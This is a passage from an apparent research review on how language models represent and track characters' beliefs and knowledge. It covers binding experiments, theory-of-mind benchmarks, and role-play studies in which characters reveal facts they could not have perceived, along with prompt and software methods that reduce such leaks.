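Most of the evidence on how models track many characters comes from lists that involve no beliefs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about one of the people, and lengthened the list to twenty groups. They ran the model on an original text and a counterfactual one, then copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer. They designed the texts so that different ways of looking up the answer would give different results. For example, if the original question is what Tim loves, the counterfactual text could be "Joe loves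 ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann.

| What the copied vector holds | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| "Second group", Ann's position in the counterfactual text | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

With two or three groups, their order explains most of what models do. With twenty, Gemma-2-2B relies solely on order just at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, order accounts for about 20% of its answers. Many of its other answers match none of the three lookups but come from groups close to the one that order indicates, so the pointer seems to become less precise rather than disappear.

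The name and the direct pointer make up for much of this. The name does most of the work when the answer comes last in its clause. It can't help with "Who loves tea?", because attention only looks backwards and the vector at "Tim" therefore contains nothing about tea. In that case the model uses the direct pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture with a score for each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

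Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the order, the name and the direct pointer indicate. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest for groups in the middle, and the other two terms each add weight to one group. The formula scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's predictions, where 1 means identical. Order alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeats the test of order on the same Gemma model and also finds that order works at the edges of the list but less well in the middle.

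The pointer that Prakash and colleagues found in belief questions consists of ordering IDs, so it should have the same weakness. In a scene with twenty people, a blurred pointer to the tenth character would sometimes land on the ninth or eleventh, and the model would attribute one character's knowledge to another mentioned nearby. Looking up the character by name could correct this, but filler text weakened that lookup. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the order signal also almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. If models track beliefs the way they track drinks, they would be especially likely to make mistakes about a character from the early chapters of a novel.

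Models also differ a lot in how many pairs they can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many name-task pairs it takes for recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For models of up to 3 billion weights, this number grows roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size multiplies it by about 1.8. They also compared 29 models of up to 12 billion weights with a coarser measure, and the limit ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test allowed. Size isn't the only factor, since Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs at every size from 410 million weights to 12 billion, while Qwen2.5 reached 24 at 3 billion. These are small models, and the pairs never change within a text, so the results are weak evidence of how many changing beliefs a frontier model can follow.

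### Wrong answers with the right information inside

When a model wrongly answers a question about a long list, it may have lost the link between the paired items or failed to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave each of 16 models eight pairs, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one pair. They trained a linear probe to read the right answer from the last token. Its median accuracy when the model answered wrongly was 29%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight. When they changed only which pair the question was about, the probe's reading usually changed too, so the probe wasn't simply detecting which words were in the text.

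They then pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's reading, without telling the system which answer was right. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. A random push of the same size corrected few errors. So in some of these failures, the model had stored the right answer at the last token, where it could still change the output.

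Most of the errors remain unexplained, however. The probe finds the right answer in only 29% of them, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the model lost the link. The push also spoiled between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right. Ravulapalli and colleagues report that the result changes when a later instruction overwrites a pair, as happens in a story when Ben repaints the cup.

Information can also be present but available only for some questions. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B on lists of characters with one trait each, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe at Bob's words can read both his trait and Alice's, in largely separate directions. The model uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's words to work out who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. But changing that copy has virtually no effect on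 its answer to whether anyone in the list is tall, because for that question the model goes back to Alice's own words. Finding Alice's trait at Bob's words therefore doesn't show that the model uses that copy to answer a particular question.

This matters for shared beliefs, which may require one word to carry links to several people. Bogdan and Lindsey tested something similar with the sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," in which the word "food" has to carry a link to each person. Most models were nearly perfect at completing statements about who prepares or consumes what when each fact had its own sentence. When the facts were combined, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, but researchers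 outside the companies can't inspect them, so it is unclear whether they put two links on one word or solve the problem another way.

### People who leave the conversation

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models track beliefs in conversations among several people. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that she has a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back. The model reads the whole conversation and is asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The right answer is that she doesn't know. The benchmark has 256 such conversations and about 10,000 questions.

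Nobody in these conversations points out that Kailey missed something, so the model has to infer it from remarks such as "I'll go grab a coffee" and apply it to everything said until she returns. CausalToM and the story of the cup, by contrast, state who saw what. The experiments on the visibility lookback do not cover cases where the model has to infer this.

Kim and colleagues ask about each piece of information in six ways. The model has to describe Kailey's belief in its own words, choose it from two options, list everyone who could answer the question about the dog, list everyone who knows the breed, and answer yes-or-no versions of both list questions. All six answers depend on who was present when Linda spoke. In 2023, thirteen models including GPT-4 did far worse than people, especially when they had to answer every question in a set correctly. A model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned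 on the benchmark beat the human score on individual question types but fell well short of it on complete sets.

Kim and colleagues regard such inconsistency as a sign of "illusory" theory of mind, but part of it comes from errors on individual questions adding up. A model that answers each of six questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get a complete set right only 53% of the time. Low scores on complete sets therefore show that a model can't reliably use a record of who was present for every form of question, but they don't show that it lacks such a record.

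The 2023 scores are out of date. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scores 76% on an existing benchmark of 10,000 questions that seems to be FANToM, where guessing gives 50%. That is a clear improvement, but the average doesn't show how often the model answers every question in a set correctly.

### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

Characters also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, which psychologists call *second-order* beliefs. Suppose a cup is red but Ben thinks it is blue, and Anna knows both facts. A model should complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue", although both the truth and Anna's own belief are "red".

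The number of such beliefs grows quickly. With $n$ characters there are $n$ views of the cup and $n(n-1)$ views of someone else's view. For four characters, that makes 4 and 12, and one more level of nesting adds 36. Sclar and her co-workers, whose belief graphs also cover these nested beliefs, argued in 2023 that models would not learn to track them through scale alone, because the ability is inherently symbolic.

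In an appendix they call preliminary, Steele and colleagues studied how a model handles nested beliefs without such graphs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained to control what Ben thinks also controlled what Anna thinks Ben thinks, recovering 90% of its range. The reverse transfer was complete. The model therefore seems to write the nested colour into the same value slot as any other colour, with no separate place for Anna's beliefs about Ben's beliefs.

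A model could show high transfer on that test by ignoring "Anna thinks" and answering the simpler question, because in the example above, Ben's belief and Anna's belief about it are both "blue". The router test avoids this by using stories about deception with three different values. For example, the cup could be red, while Ben thinks it is blue and convinces Anna that he thinks it is green. On these stories, the routers for nested and ordinary belief were separate, and neither could replace the other, even partly. But Steele and colleagues found this in a different model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, so they have not shown the shared slot and the separate router together in one model. Their companion paper reports a similar pattern for a painting of a photograph in more than one model family.

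On these questions, base models with up to 32 billion weights usually wrongly gave the cup's true colour. Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time as a base model and 94% after instruction tuning, and larger tuned models made no errors. Worked examples raised the base model's accuracy only to 11%, but a prompt that had it first state what Ben believes and then what Anna believes about that raised it to 99%. The prompt added no facts about the cup, so the base model must have had the information but failed to combine the steps without help, which is a fairly clear failure of selection.

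### Altered stories

A model might pass belief tests by matching them to a familiar kind of story. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by changing details that should reverse the answer. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but got the person's belief wrong in the altered ones.

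Models tend to err by falling back on what is true, but here GPT-3.5 attributed a false belief to someone who could see the truth. It may have matched the story to a familiar type and produced the usual answer for it.

Keller and Eisenmann also describe a reply by Pi and co-workers (2025), who found that many of the errors on Ullman's stories come from a poor understanding of the physical world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not infer that a person looking at one sees what is inside. When Pi and co-workers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. In those cases, the model could infer the person's belief once it was told what they saw, so better belief tracking wouldn't have fixed the error. However, spelling this out also removes the clue that made the story misleading, so the reply doesn't rule out that the model was partly following a familiar template.

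GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its successors were probably trained on Ullman's stories, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on the same alterations. They tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models performed consistently better on altered stories and prompts. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a more reliable search for the right solution rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Claude was the only model they could run both with and without reasoning, so the other comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between models.

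Smaller models can still fail when a story is reworded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 88% of Steele and colleagues' nested questions correctly in one kind of story. When they asked the same kind of question about an object that someone moves, its accuracy fell to between 57% and 65%, and it mostly chose its answer by the order in which the story mentioned the two places. Models with about 70 billion weights answered every question correctly in both versions.

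*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, by Sean Trott and co-workers, also found an effect of size among 41 open-weight models. According to Steele and colleagues' summary, larger models responded more strongly to what a character could have known, and the statistics of language did not fully explain the effect in people. Small models' errors are therefore poor evidence about large ones, although a stronger response can come from better inference or from training on more stories like these.

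### Predicting what a character will do

The tests so far ask what a character thinks, which prompts the model to consider that character's view. Yang and colleagues removed this cue. In one of their stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus in a park. Deeper in the trees, Rufus stops beside an injured person. Mark calls, but the dog doesn't return. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so the correct answer is that he will look for Rufus.

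There are 500 such questions, based on stories people had published online. In a second task, the model reads longer stories and decides whether a character acts on knowledge they could not have. Half of these stories contain such an error.

| | Next action correct | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% |
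| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% |

GPT-4o did no better on the first task than guessing, which would score 50%, and even the best model scored far below people. On the second task, the models differed mostly in how readily they reported an error. GPT-5.4 reported almost none, while Gemini 3 Pro reported errors in most stories, including sound ones. The human scores are approximate because they come from two people who answered 50 questions per task. Companies have released stronger models since these tests.

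Longer reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 chose the right action 57% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest. This does not necessarily conflict with de Haan and colleagues' findings. Reasoning should help a model that is already working out what a character knows, but nothing in the question about Mark prompts it to do that.

An instruction to pay attention to what the characters know raised accuracy on the first task by almost 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models don't yet understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But models may often be able to work out what Mark knows and not do so unless prompted. This explanation seems to fit the result at least as well, because a model that lacked this understanding should gain little from the reminder.

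But the reminder may also give away part of the answer. On the first task, the right option is always what someone without the knowledge would do. A model that reads an instruction about characters' knowledge could learn to prefer that option without working out anything about Mark. Mixing in stories where the character does find out would remove this shortcut.

The instruction to consider what the character could know also helped when Yang and colleagues asked models to identify the faulty sentences in flawed stories. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the actual faulty sentences. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12, and 0.30 when they highlighted the faulty event and the knowledge behind it so that the model didn't have to search for them. Adding the instruction raised the score to 0.61, so searching a long text is only part of the difficulty.

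These results don't isolate a failure to use correct information about a character, because Yang and colleagues ask what Mark does and not what he knows. A model that has Mark call an ambulance may have misjudged his knowledge, or judged it correctly and ignored it. Yuling Gu and co-workers built the SimpleToM benchmark to expose this gap between stating what a character knows and predicting what the character does. Asking both questions about the same story can show that a model has the right information about a character but does not apply it. Probes could make the test stricter in open-weight models. If a probe showed that a model represented Mark as unaware of the injured person in the same run where it had him call for help, the model would have stored and selected his view correctly and then predicted his action from its own information.

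## Whether a played character uses facts in the prompt that it should not know

A model that plays a character often has the whole scene in its prompt, including facts the character should not know. Researchers have tested how much these facts change a conversation by comparing simulations in which each character has private information with simulations in which one model has everyone's information.

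### One model writing every part

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, simulated conversations between two people who each want something. They built on SOTOPIA, a collection of 90 social scenarios and 40 characters with backgrounds, secrets and private goals. In one scenario, a person is selling an antique chair for $100, and the other person's goal is to buy it for $80. The researchers ran the scenarios in three modes:

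- In *SCRIPT* mode, one model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation.
- In *AGENTS* mode, each character has its own model, which doesn't see the other character's goal or secrets. The two models take turns.
- In *MINDREADERS* mode, each character also has its own model, but both models see everything.

SCRIPT and AGENTS differ both in how much the writer of each line knows and in whether one writer controls both sides. The researchers added MINDREADERS to separate the two effects. They used five pairs of characters for each scenario, for a total of 450 simulations per model in each mode. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

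| Model | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Both modes with full information scored higher than AGENTS. Full information alone closed most of the gap between AGENTS and SCRIPT for Mixtral, and about a third of it for GPT-3.5.

In one task, two strangers at a party, Donovan and Benjamin, each have a list of friends and try to find out whether they have one in common. Both know a man called Jacob. In a SCRIPT conversation, Donovan makes some small talk and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, though Benjamin has said nothing that points to Jacob and Donovan has four other friends he could have asked about. On average, the shared friend's name first comes up 13% of the way into a SCRIPT conversation and 39% of the way into an AGENTS one. MINDREADERS scored about as well as SCRIPT in this task, so the extra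 success came from access to both characters' information.

The results were different for bargaining, where SCRIPT conversations ended in a deal 94% of the time and AGENTS conversations only 30% of the time, because the separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Here MINDREADERS did significantly worse than SCRIPT. A single writer can have both sides agree, which has little to do with what either character knows.

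Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 SCRIPT conversations and put it back in AGENTS mode. Its conversations became about as natural as the scripts, according to human raters, and it closed 93% of deals. In the search for a mutual friend it had picked up the habit of naming a friend straight away, but without Benjamin's list it named the wrong ones. The researchers report almost no improvement on that task. (An appendix table contradicts them with a near-perfect score there and a very low one for bargaining, so the conversations and the deal rates are better evidence than the scores.)

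It isn't always clear which mode a simulation uses. The researchers had to read the source code of Joon Sung Park and colleagues' well-known simulated town to discover that an early version generated conversations in something like SCRIPT mode.

In these experiments, information from the prompt appears in the characters' lines. This doesn't show that a model is unable to leave it out, because the MINDREADERS prompt lists Benjamin's friends but doesn't specify that Donovan has never heard of them. In Zhang's 2026 experiments, the model is told what the character can perceive.

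### Twin scenes

In one of Zhang's scenes, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district. The prompt describes the scene in the kind of structured data that a game keeps. Alex says, "The glove is in the church," and a field marks the remark as inaudible to Mira. Her companion then asks what she learned about the item and its location, and she should have nothing to report because she did not hear Alex.

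A reply that mentions the church doesn't yet prove a leak, since a character could guess a likely place. Each scene therefore has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. The *target* is the fact in the scene that the model reads, and the *foil* is the fact in the twin. For each reply, *net use* is

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil}),$$

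where $I(\text{target})$ is 1 if the reply names the target's object or place and 0 otherwise, and $I(\text{foil})$ is the same for the foil. Guesses cancel out when one averages over the two scenes.

| What Mira does | $D$ in the glove scene | $D$ in the broom scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats Alex's remark | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Guesses "the church" both times | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
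| Says that she has heard nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

In both scenes, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, played Mira as knowing about a remark she had not heard. In one, she claimed to have heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". In the twin scene, she reported the broom in the stairwell in almost the same words. In separate runs, the model answered "No" both times when asked out of character whether Mira had heard the remark.

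Averaged over many scenes, net use runs from 0 percentage points (pp), when the hidden fact has no effect on the replies, to 100 pp, when every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's. This average can't show that any particular reply contains a leak, but correct guesses were rare. When noise of the same form replaced the speech, replies hit the target 0.3% of the time.

A model whose characters never reported anything would also score 0. Zhang therefore also measures *permitted use*, the share of replies that use the content when the character can perceive it. A program scores the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Its labels for target use matched those of human annotators in 773 of 782 replies. These replies came from two samples, the smaller labelled by an outside annotator and the larger by an author.

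### Speech a character cannot hear or understand

In the main experiment, 11 open-weight models, none larger than 40 billion weights, play one of three characters from a role-playing game. Somebody speaks, and a companion who missed what was said asks the character about it. The character either can't hear the speech, which is in English, or doesn't speak its language, which is Chinese, Japanese or Spanish.

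Net use averaged 72 pp for speech the character couldn't hear and 67 pp for speech in a foreign language when the prompt only listed the languages the character speaks. All 11 models were above 45 pp in both cases. Gemma-4-31B, playing someone who had heard nothing, summed up the conversation as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Under a stricter score, which counts a reply only if it names both the object and the place, net use was still 55 pp for unheard speech and 48 pp for foreign speech.

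The companion's question accounts for part of this. Net use was 82 pp when the companion asked what was said, but still 53 pp when the companion asked only whether the character had caught the words and 50 pp when the companion asked what to do next. The result also doesn't depend much on the game, since present-day scenes with original characters gave 50 pp.

Stating the limit more clearly helped, but not enough. Compared with the list of languages, a field marking that the character did not understand the speech lowered net use by 22 pp, and a plain sentence stating that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 33 pp. Even with that sentence, net use stayed between 39 and 69 pp in six of the 11 models and fell below 20 pp in only three.

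How the prompt expresses a limit on what a character can hear or understand can matter more than which limit it is. When a field on each remark marks the limit, unheard speech leaks 27 percentage points more than speech marked as not understood. When the scene's description instead says that the character can't hear, unheard speech leaks less than foreign speech does when the prompt gives only a list of languages, by 20 points. These results therefore don't show that hearing is harder for models than language.

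Most of the models could state the limit correctly. When asked out of character whether the character could hear and understand foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in 87% to 100% of scenes. The other, GLM-4.7-Flash, always said that the character understood, so its leaks under the list of languages come from misreading the scene. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, net use was 68 percentage points, about the same as over all scenes. For unheard speech, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano misread the scene often enough to explain part of their leaks.

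SimpleToM finds the same gap in questions about stories. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for role-playing models, uses facts that the model learned in training and tests separately whether it recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it respects them. Sometimes a model acknowledges a limit and violates it in the same reply. One character in Zhang's experiments said that she couldn't understand a word the speakers were saying, then added that it was something about the parking lot.

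Among small models, leaking grew with size. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 percentage points at 0.8 billion weights to 83 at 9 billion. The smallest models may leak less only because they fail to pick out or translate the content.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

In a further experiment, Zhang tested two other reasons a character might not know something. Another person may put an object away out of the character's sight, or send a private message that the character can't read. Zhang first used 96 scenes, then confirmed the results on 96 new ones with invented characters that could not have appeared in any model's training data. All 11 models leaked in the new scenes, on average by the amounts below.

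| What the character can't access | Net use |
|---|---|
| Speech it can't hear | 75 pp |
| A private message to someone else | 72 pp |
| An action it can't see | 61 pp |
| Speech in a language it doesn't know | 36 pp |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of secret. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used what was said in a foreign language but repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies. Gemma-4-12B reached 79 pp on private messages but only 24 pp on hidden actions. A model that passes a test with one kind of secret may well fail with another.

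Leaks also persisted after four rounds of neutral conversation, when four of the models still had net use of 51 to 71 percentage points with the original event in the prompt. For foreign speech, net use rose by 16 percentage points over those rounds.

The same four models also leaked hidden facts through their characters' actions. Zhang had the characters choose between two places to search, when a fact they couldn't access pointed to one of them. They chose place A 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the fact pointed to A than when it pointed to B. If the fact had no influence, the difference would be zero. In a game, such a leak is harder to notice than a spoken one, because a guard who walks straight to the right hiding place may look clever or lucky. A researcher simulating how news spreads through a town would wrongly record that a character who acted on the news had heard it.

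### Proprietary models

Zhang also tested six commercial models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model much larger than the other 11. These tests used only the question about what was said, which produces the most leaks, so the comparable figures for the 11 smaller models are about 82 and 87 pp rather than 67 and 72. The table's right column gives net use of unheard speech after a change of format.

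| Model | Foreign speech, languages listed | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | from 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | from 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | from 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | from 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | from 0.0 to 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | from 0.5 to 13.0 |
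| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | from 6.2 to 67.2 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, and their characters still reported permitted speech about 99% of the time, so the task can be solved without having characters refuse to talk. For the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leakage reached 36 pp when a field stated that the character hadn't understood the speech, higher than with the list of languages alone. All six could translate the speech and state the character's limits, so misreading doesn't explain the remaining leaks.

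DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved like the small models, which suggests that size doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. The companies may have trained their models to follow such instructions or to keep information confidential, but the paper has no evidence on the cause. The results come from single runs, with reasoning at the lowest setting each service allows.

### When a change of layout brings the leaks back

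Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 pp in the main experiment but at no more than 4 pp in the experiment with four kinds of secret. Qwen3.8-27B's leakage fell from 60 to 9 pp. The limit was the same in both experiments, so something in the prompt format must have caused the drop.

Zhang started with prompts on which the two models did well and swapped in features of the other format one at a time: the general instructions, the character's description, the layout of the scene data, and the companion's question. For Gemma-4-31B, changing the layout alone raised net use from 0 to about 62 pp, and to 96 pp in a repeat with new scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the layout had a much smaller effect, but changing the character's description raised net use from 9 to 68 pp. In two other open models, changing only the question raised net use to 100 pp.

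The table's right column shows the effect of changing all four features together. Results for four of the proprietary models barely changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 began to use facts the character should not know. For Gemini, changing the layout or the description alone had no effect, so testing each change separately would have missed the problem. Averaged over the 11 smaller open models, the four changes together raised net use from 64 to 97 percentage points.

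The changes barely reduced permitted use, which stayed between 80% and 100% when averaged over the models. So the new format affected whether the models kept to the limit on what the character knows, but didn't make them generally more talkative or worse at reading the scene. An evaluation in one format is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a game that lays out its data differently.

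### Writing as the character, the author or the narrator

One explanation for the leaks is that models continue a scene as an all-knowing author would. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things that the characters fail to notice, so training on fiction gives a model many examples of text that includes information the characters lack.

Zhang tested this by giving the models the same scenes under different instructions.

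| The model writes as | Foreign speech | Unheard speech |
|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 pp | 87 pp |
| The scene's author, writing the character's line | 76 pp | 81 pp |
| A narrator describing the scene | 95 pp | 97 pp |

A narrator is allowed to know what was said, so the narrator's high scores only confirm that the content was available to the models. The author's scores are more informative, because a competent author wouldn't let a character repeat something she hadn't heard. Models leaked almost as much in this role as when they played the character.

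That fits the explanation from fiction, but it doesn't rule out others. Developers also train these models to give helpful answers, and the companion asks a direct question whose answer is in the prompt. A habit of answering questions would produce leaks in both roles. This explanation has some support, because leaks are most common when the companion asks for the content. But it can't fully explain the leaks, because characters also leak when the companion asks what to do next, and because changing the layout affects leaks without changing the question.

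Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 percentage points. It also lowered permitted use by 9 percentage points, so some characters became too cautious.

Letting models reason before they reply had surprisingly little effect. In the seven open models that could be compared, reasoning left net use unchanged for foreign speech and lowered it by 8.5 pp for unheard speech. Almost all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18 pp. GLM-4.7-Flash's net use of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 pp. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, and then had the character say where the wallet was. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped from 26 to 3 pp with high reasoning effort and kept its full permitted use.

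### Which step fails

The results show that a leak usually doesn't happen because a model can't work out what the character perceives. They leave several other explanations open, because Zhang measured only what the models wrote, and the question about Mira's hearing came in a separate run. A model that answers that question correctly may still never work out, while speaking as Mira, that she missed the remark. Or it may represent that she missed it but fail to select her view when it reaches the companion's question, perhaps because nothing there activates the kind of router that separates belief from reality. It could also select her view, only for other pressures, such as the pull towards a helpful answer, to override it.

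Researchers could separate these cases in the open-weight models. They could train a linear probe to detect whether a character can perceive an event, and apply it at the point where the model begins to speak as that character. If the probe read "inaudible" in runs that leak, the model would have the information that the character can't hear the event but fail to use it. They could also copy activations from a prompt with the layout that works into a leaking run, and look for the layers where this stops the leak. Gemma-4-31B would be a good subject, since changing only the layout switches its behaviour.

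The leaks make it unlikely that these open models keep a strictly separate store for each character, unless they wrongly put the glove in Mira's store. The low leak rates in the proprietary models could occur with or without strictly separate stores.

The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single author. Its scenes are short, built from templates, and contain one hidden fact each. The results could be better or worse in a long game with many characters and secrets.

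### Filtering what the model sees

If the software already records who perceived what, it can leave whatever the character did not perceive out of the prompt. Zhang calls this a *character view*. It keeps the events the character could perceive and reduces each of the others to the part the character could observe. For example, a hidden action becomes "Alex appears to put something away". The comparison below covers six open models and two of the four kinds of secret. Permitted use is measured on speech in a foreign language that the character understands.

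| Method | Net use, unheard speech | Net use, foreign speech | Permitted use, foreign speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene with a field marking access | 57 pp | 31 pp | 92% |
| The same, plus a written rule | 34 pp | 32 pp | 96% |
| The model filters the scene itself | 48 pp | 2 pp | 63% |
| Software deletes the hidden events | 0 pp | 0 pp | 88% |
| Character view | 0 pp | 0 pp | 88% |

The character view ended the leaks, as expected, because the prompt no longer contained the facts. It also removed the effect on where characters search. Deleting the hidden events removed that effect equally well, but characters then missed things they should have noticed. In the scenes with four of the models, characters mentioned the part of an event they could observe in only 32% of replies after deletion, compared with 100% under the character view.

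Models filtered their own input poorly. They often left in speech the character had not heard, and they removed foreign speech the character understood. Qwen3.8-27B replaced Japanese speech with a note that Casey says something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese, and its use of information the character was allowed to know fell from 86% to zero.

A gentler version asks the model to list what the character can perceive and then answer from the list. In the main experiment, this cut net use by 65% on average and reduced permitted use of speech that reached the character through a translator by only 2 percentage points. That drop was about 5 points for Chinese and zero for Spanish. The method worked well for models that wrote accurate lists, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, so the lists couldn't keep those facts out of its answers.

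### Spelling out what a character does not know

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, argue against hiding the events a character missed when a model answers questions about characters in stories. SimToM, a prompt by Alex Wilf and co-workers, has the model delete those events before it answers. Deleting them requires the model to write its output in a strict form, and models make mistakes when they do so.

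Jeon and Lee first tested whether models could handle events hidden from a character if the text said plainly that the character didn't know about them. They took stories from a version of ToMi that records who perceived each event, and put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before every event Liam missed. Accuracy rose substantially on false-belief questions and didn't fall on true-belief questions.

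Ordinary stories don't label which events a character knows about, so PICTURE has the model write the labels. The first prompt asks which events the character does and does not know about and tells the model to think step by step. A second prompt extracts the answer from that reasoning. The full story stays in the model's context throughout.

On false-belief questions, PICTURE beat the best of the other prompts by 7.3 percentage points on average, over four models and three benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conversations in FANToM rose from 80% with SimToM to 92%. The prompt also helped three newer small models. For GPT-3.5, Jeon and Lee checked the intermediate steps on 50 ToMi questions by hand:

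- SimToM treated events that the character had missed as known in 18% of cases, and PICTURE did so in 2%.
- SimToM treated events that the character had witnessed as unknown in 30% of cases, and PICTURE did so in 6%.

When the researchers added a deletion step after PICTURE's explanation, accuracy on false-belief questions in FANToM fell from 58% to 35%. However, Agentic-ToM, a more elaborate method that hides events and uses extra tools, outperformed PICTURE on that benchmark, scoring 65%. PICTURE's remaining errors mostly come from its explanation. In 40 of 50 sampled failures, the model got the character's view wrong, for example by confusing whether someone left a room before or after an object moved.

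The advice to reveal a character's ignorance seems to conflict with the finding that hiding what the character doesn't know works best in role-play because the two studies differ in who does the hiding. In the character view, software filters the scene using a correct record of who perceived what. With SimToM, the model has to work out that record and then apply it, and both studies found that models delete things they should keep. Software should do the filtering when a reliable record exists. Otherwise, asking a model to write out what the character doesn't know looks safer than asking it to cut the text.

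PICTURE's gains may not fully carry over to role-play, because Jeon and Lee tested only questions about characters. Zhang's scenes also state a lack of knowledge, in a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language, and most models still leaked. A model can correctly state what the character doesn't know and still have the character say it, as GLM-4.7-Flash did.

### Filtering a whole novel

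Game software records who was in the room, but for a novel somebody has to build that record. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built one for ReverieMem, the system that tags facts by which characters can see them. A language model extracts the novel's facts scene by scene and tags each one with the characters who could know it because they took part, were watching, or shared in common knowledge. The researchers check these tags against the text. When the system plays Inspector Lestrade, it retrieves only facts with his tag, so he can't confirm a deduction that Holmes made in his absence.

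The test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, each with an option to say that the character can't answer. The system should choose that option when the character couldn't know the fact, and otherwise pick the fact.

| System | Correct on facts the character could know | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search over the whole book | 64% | 10% |
| ReverieMem | 68% | 81% |
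| ReverieMem without the restriction to visible facts | 55% | 50% |
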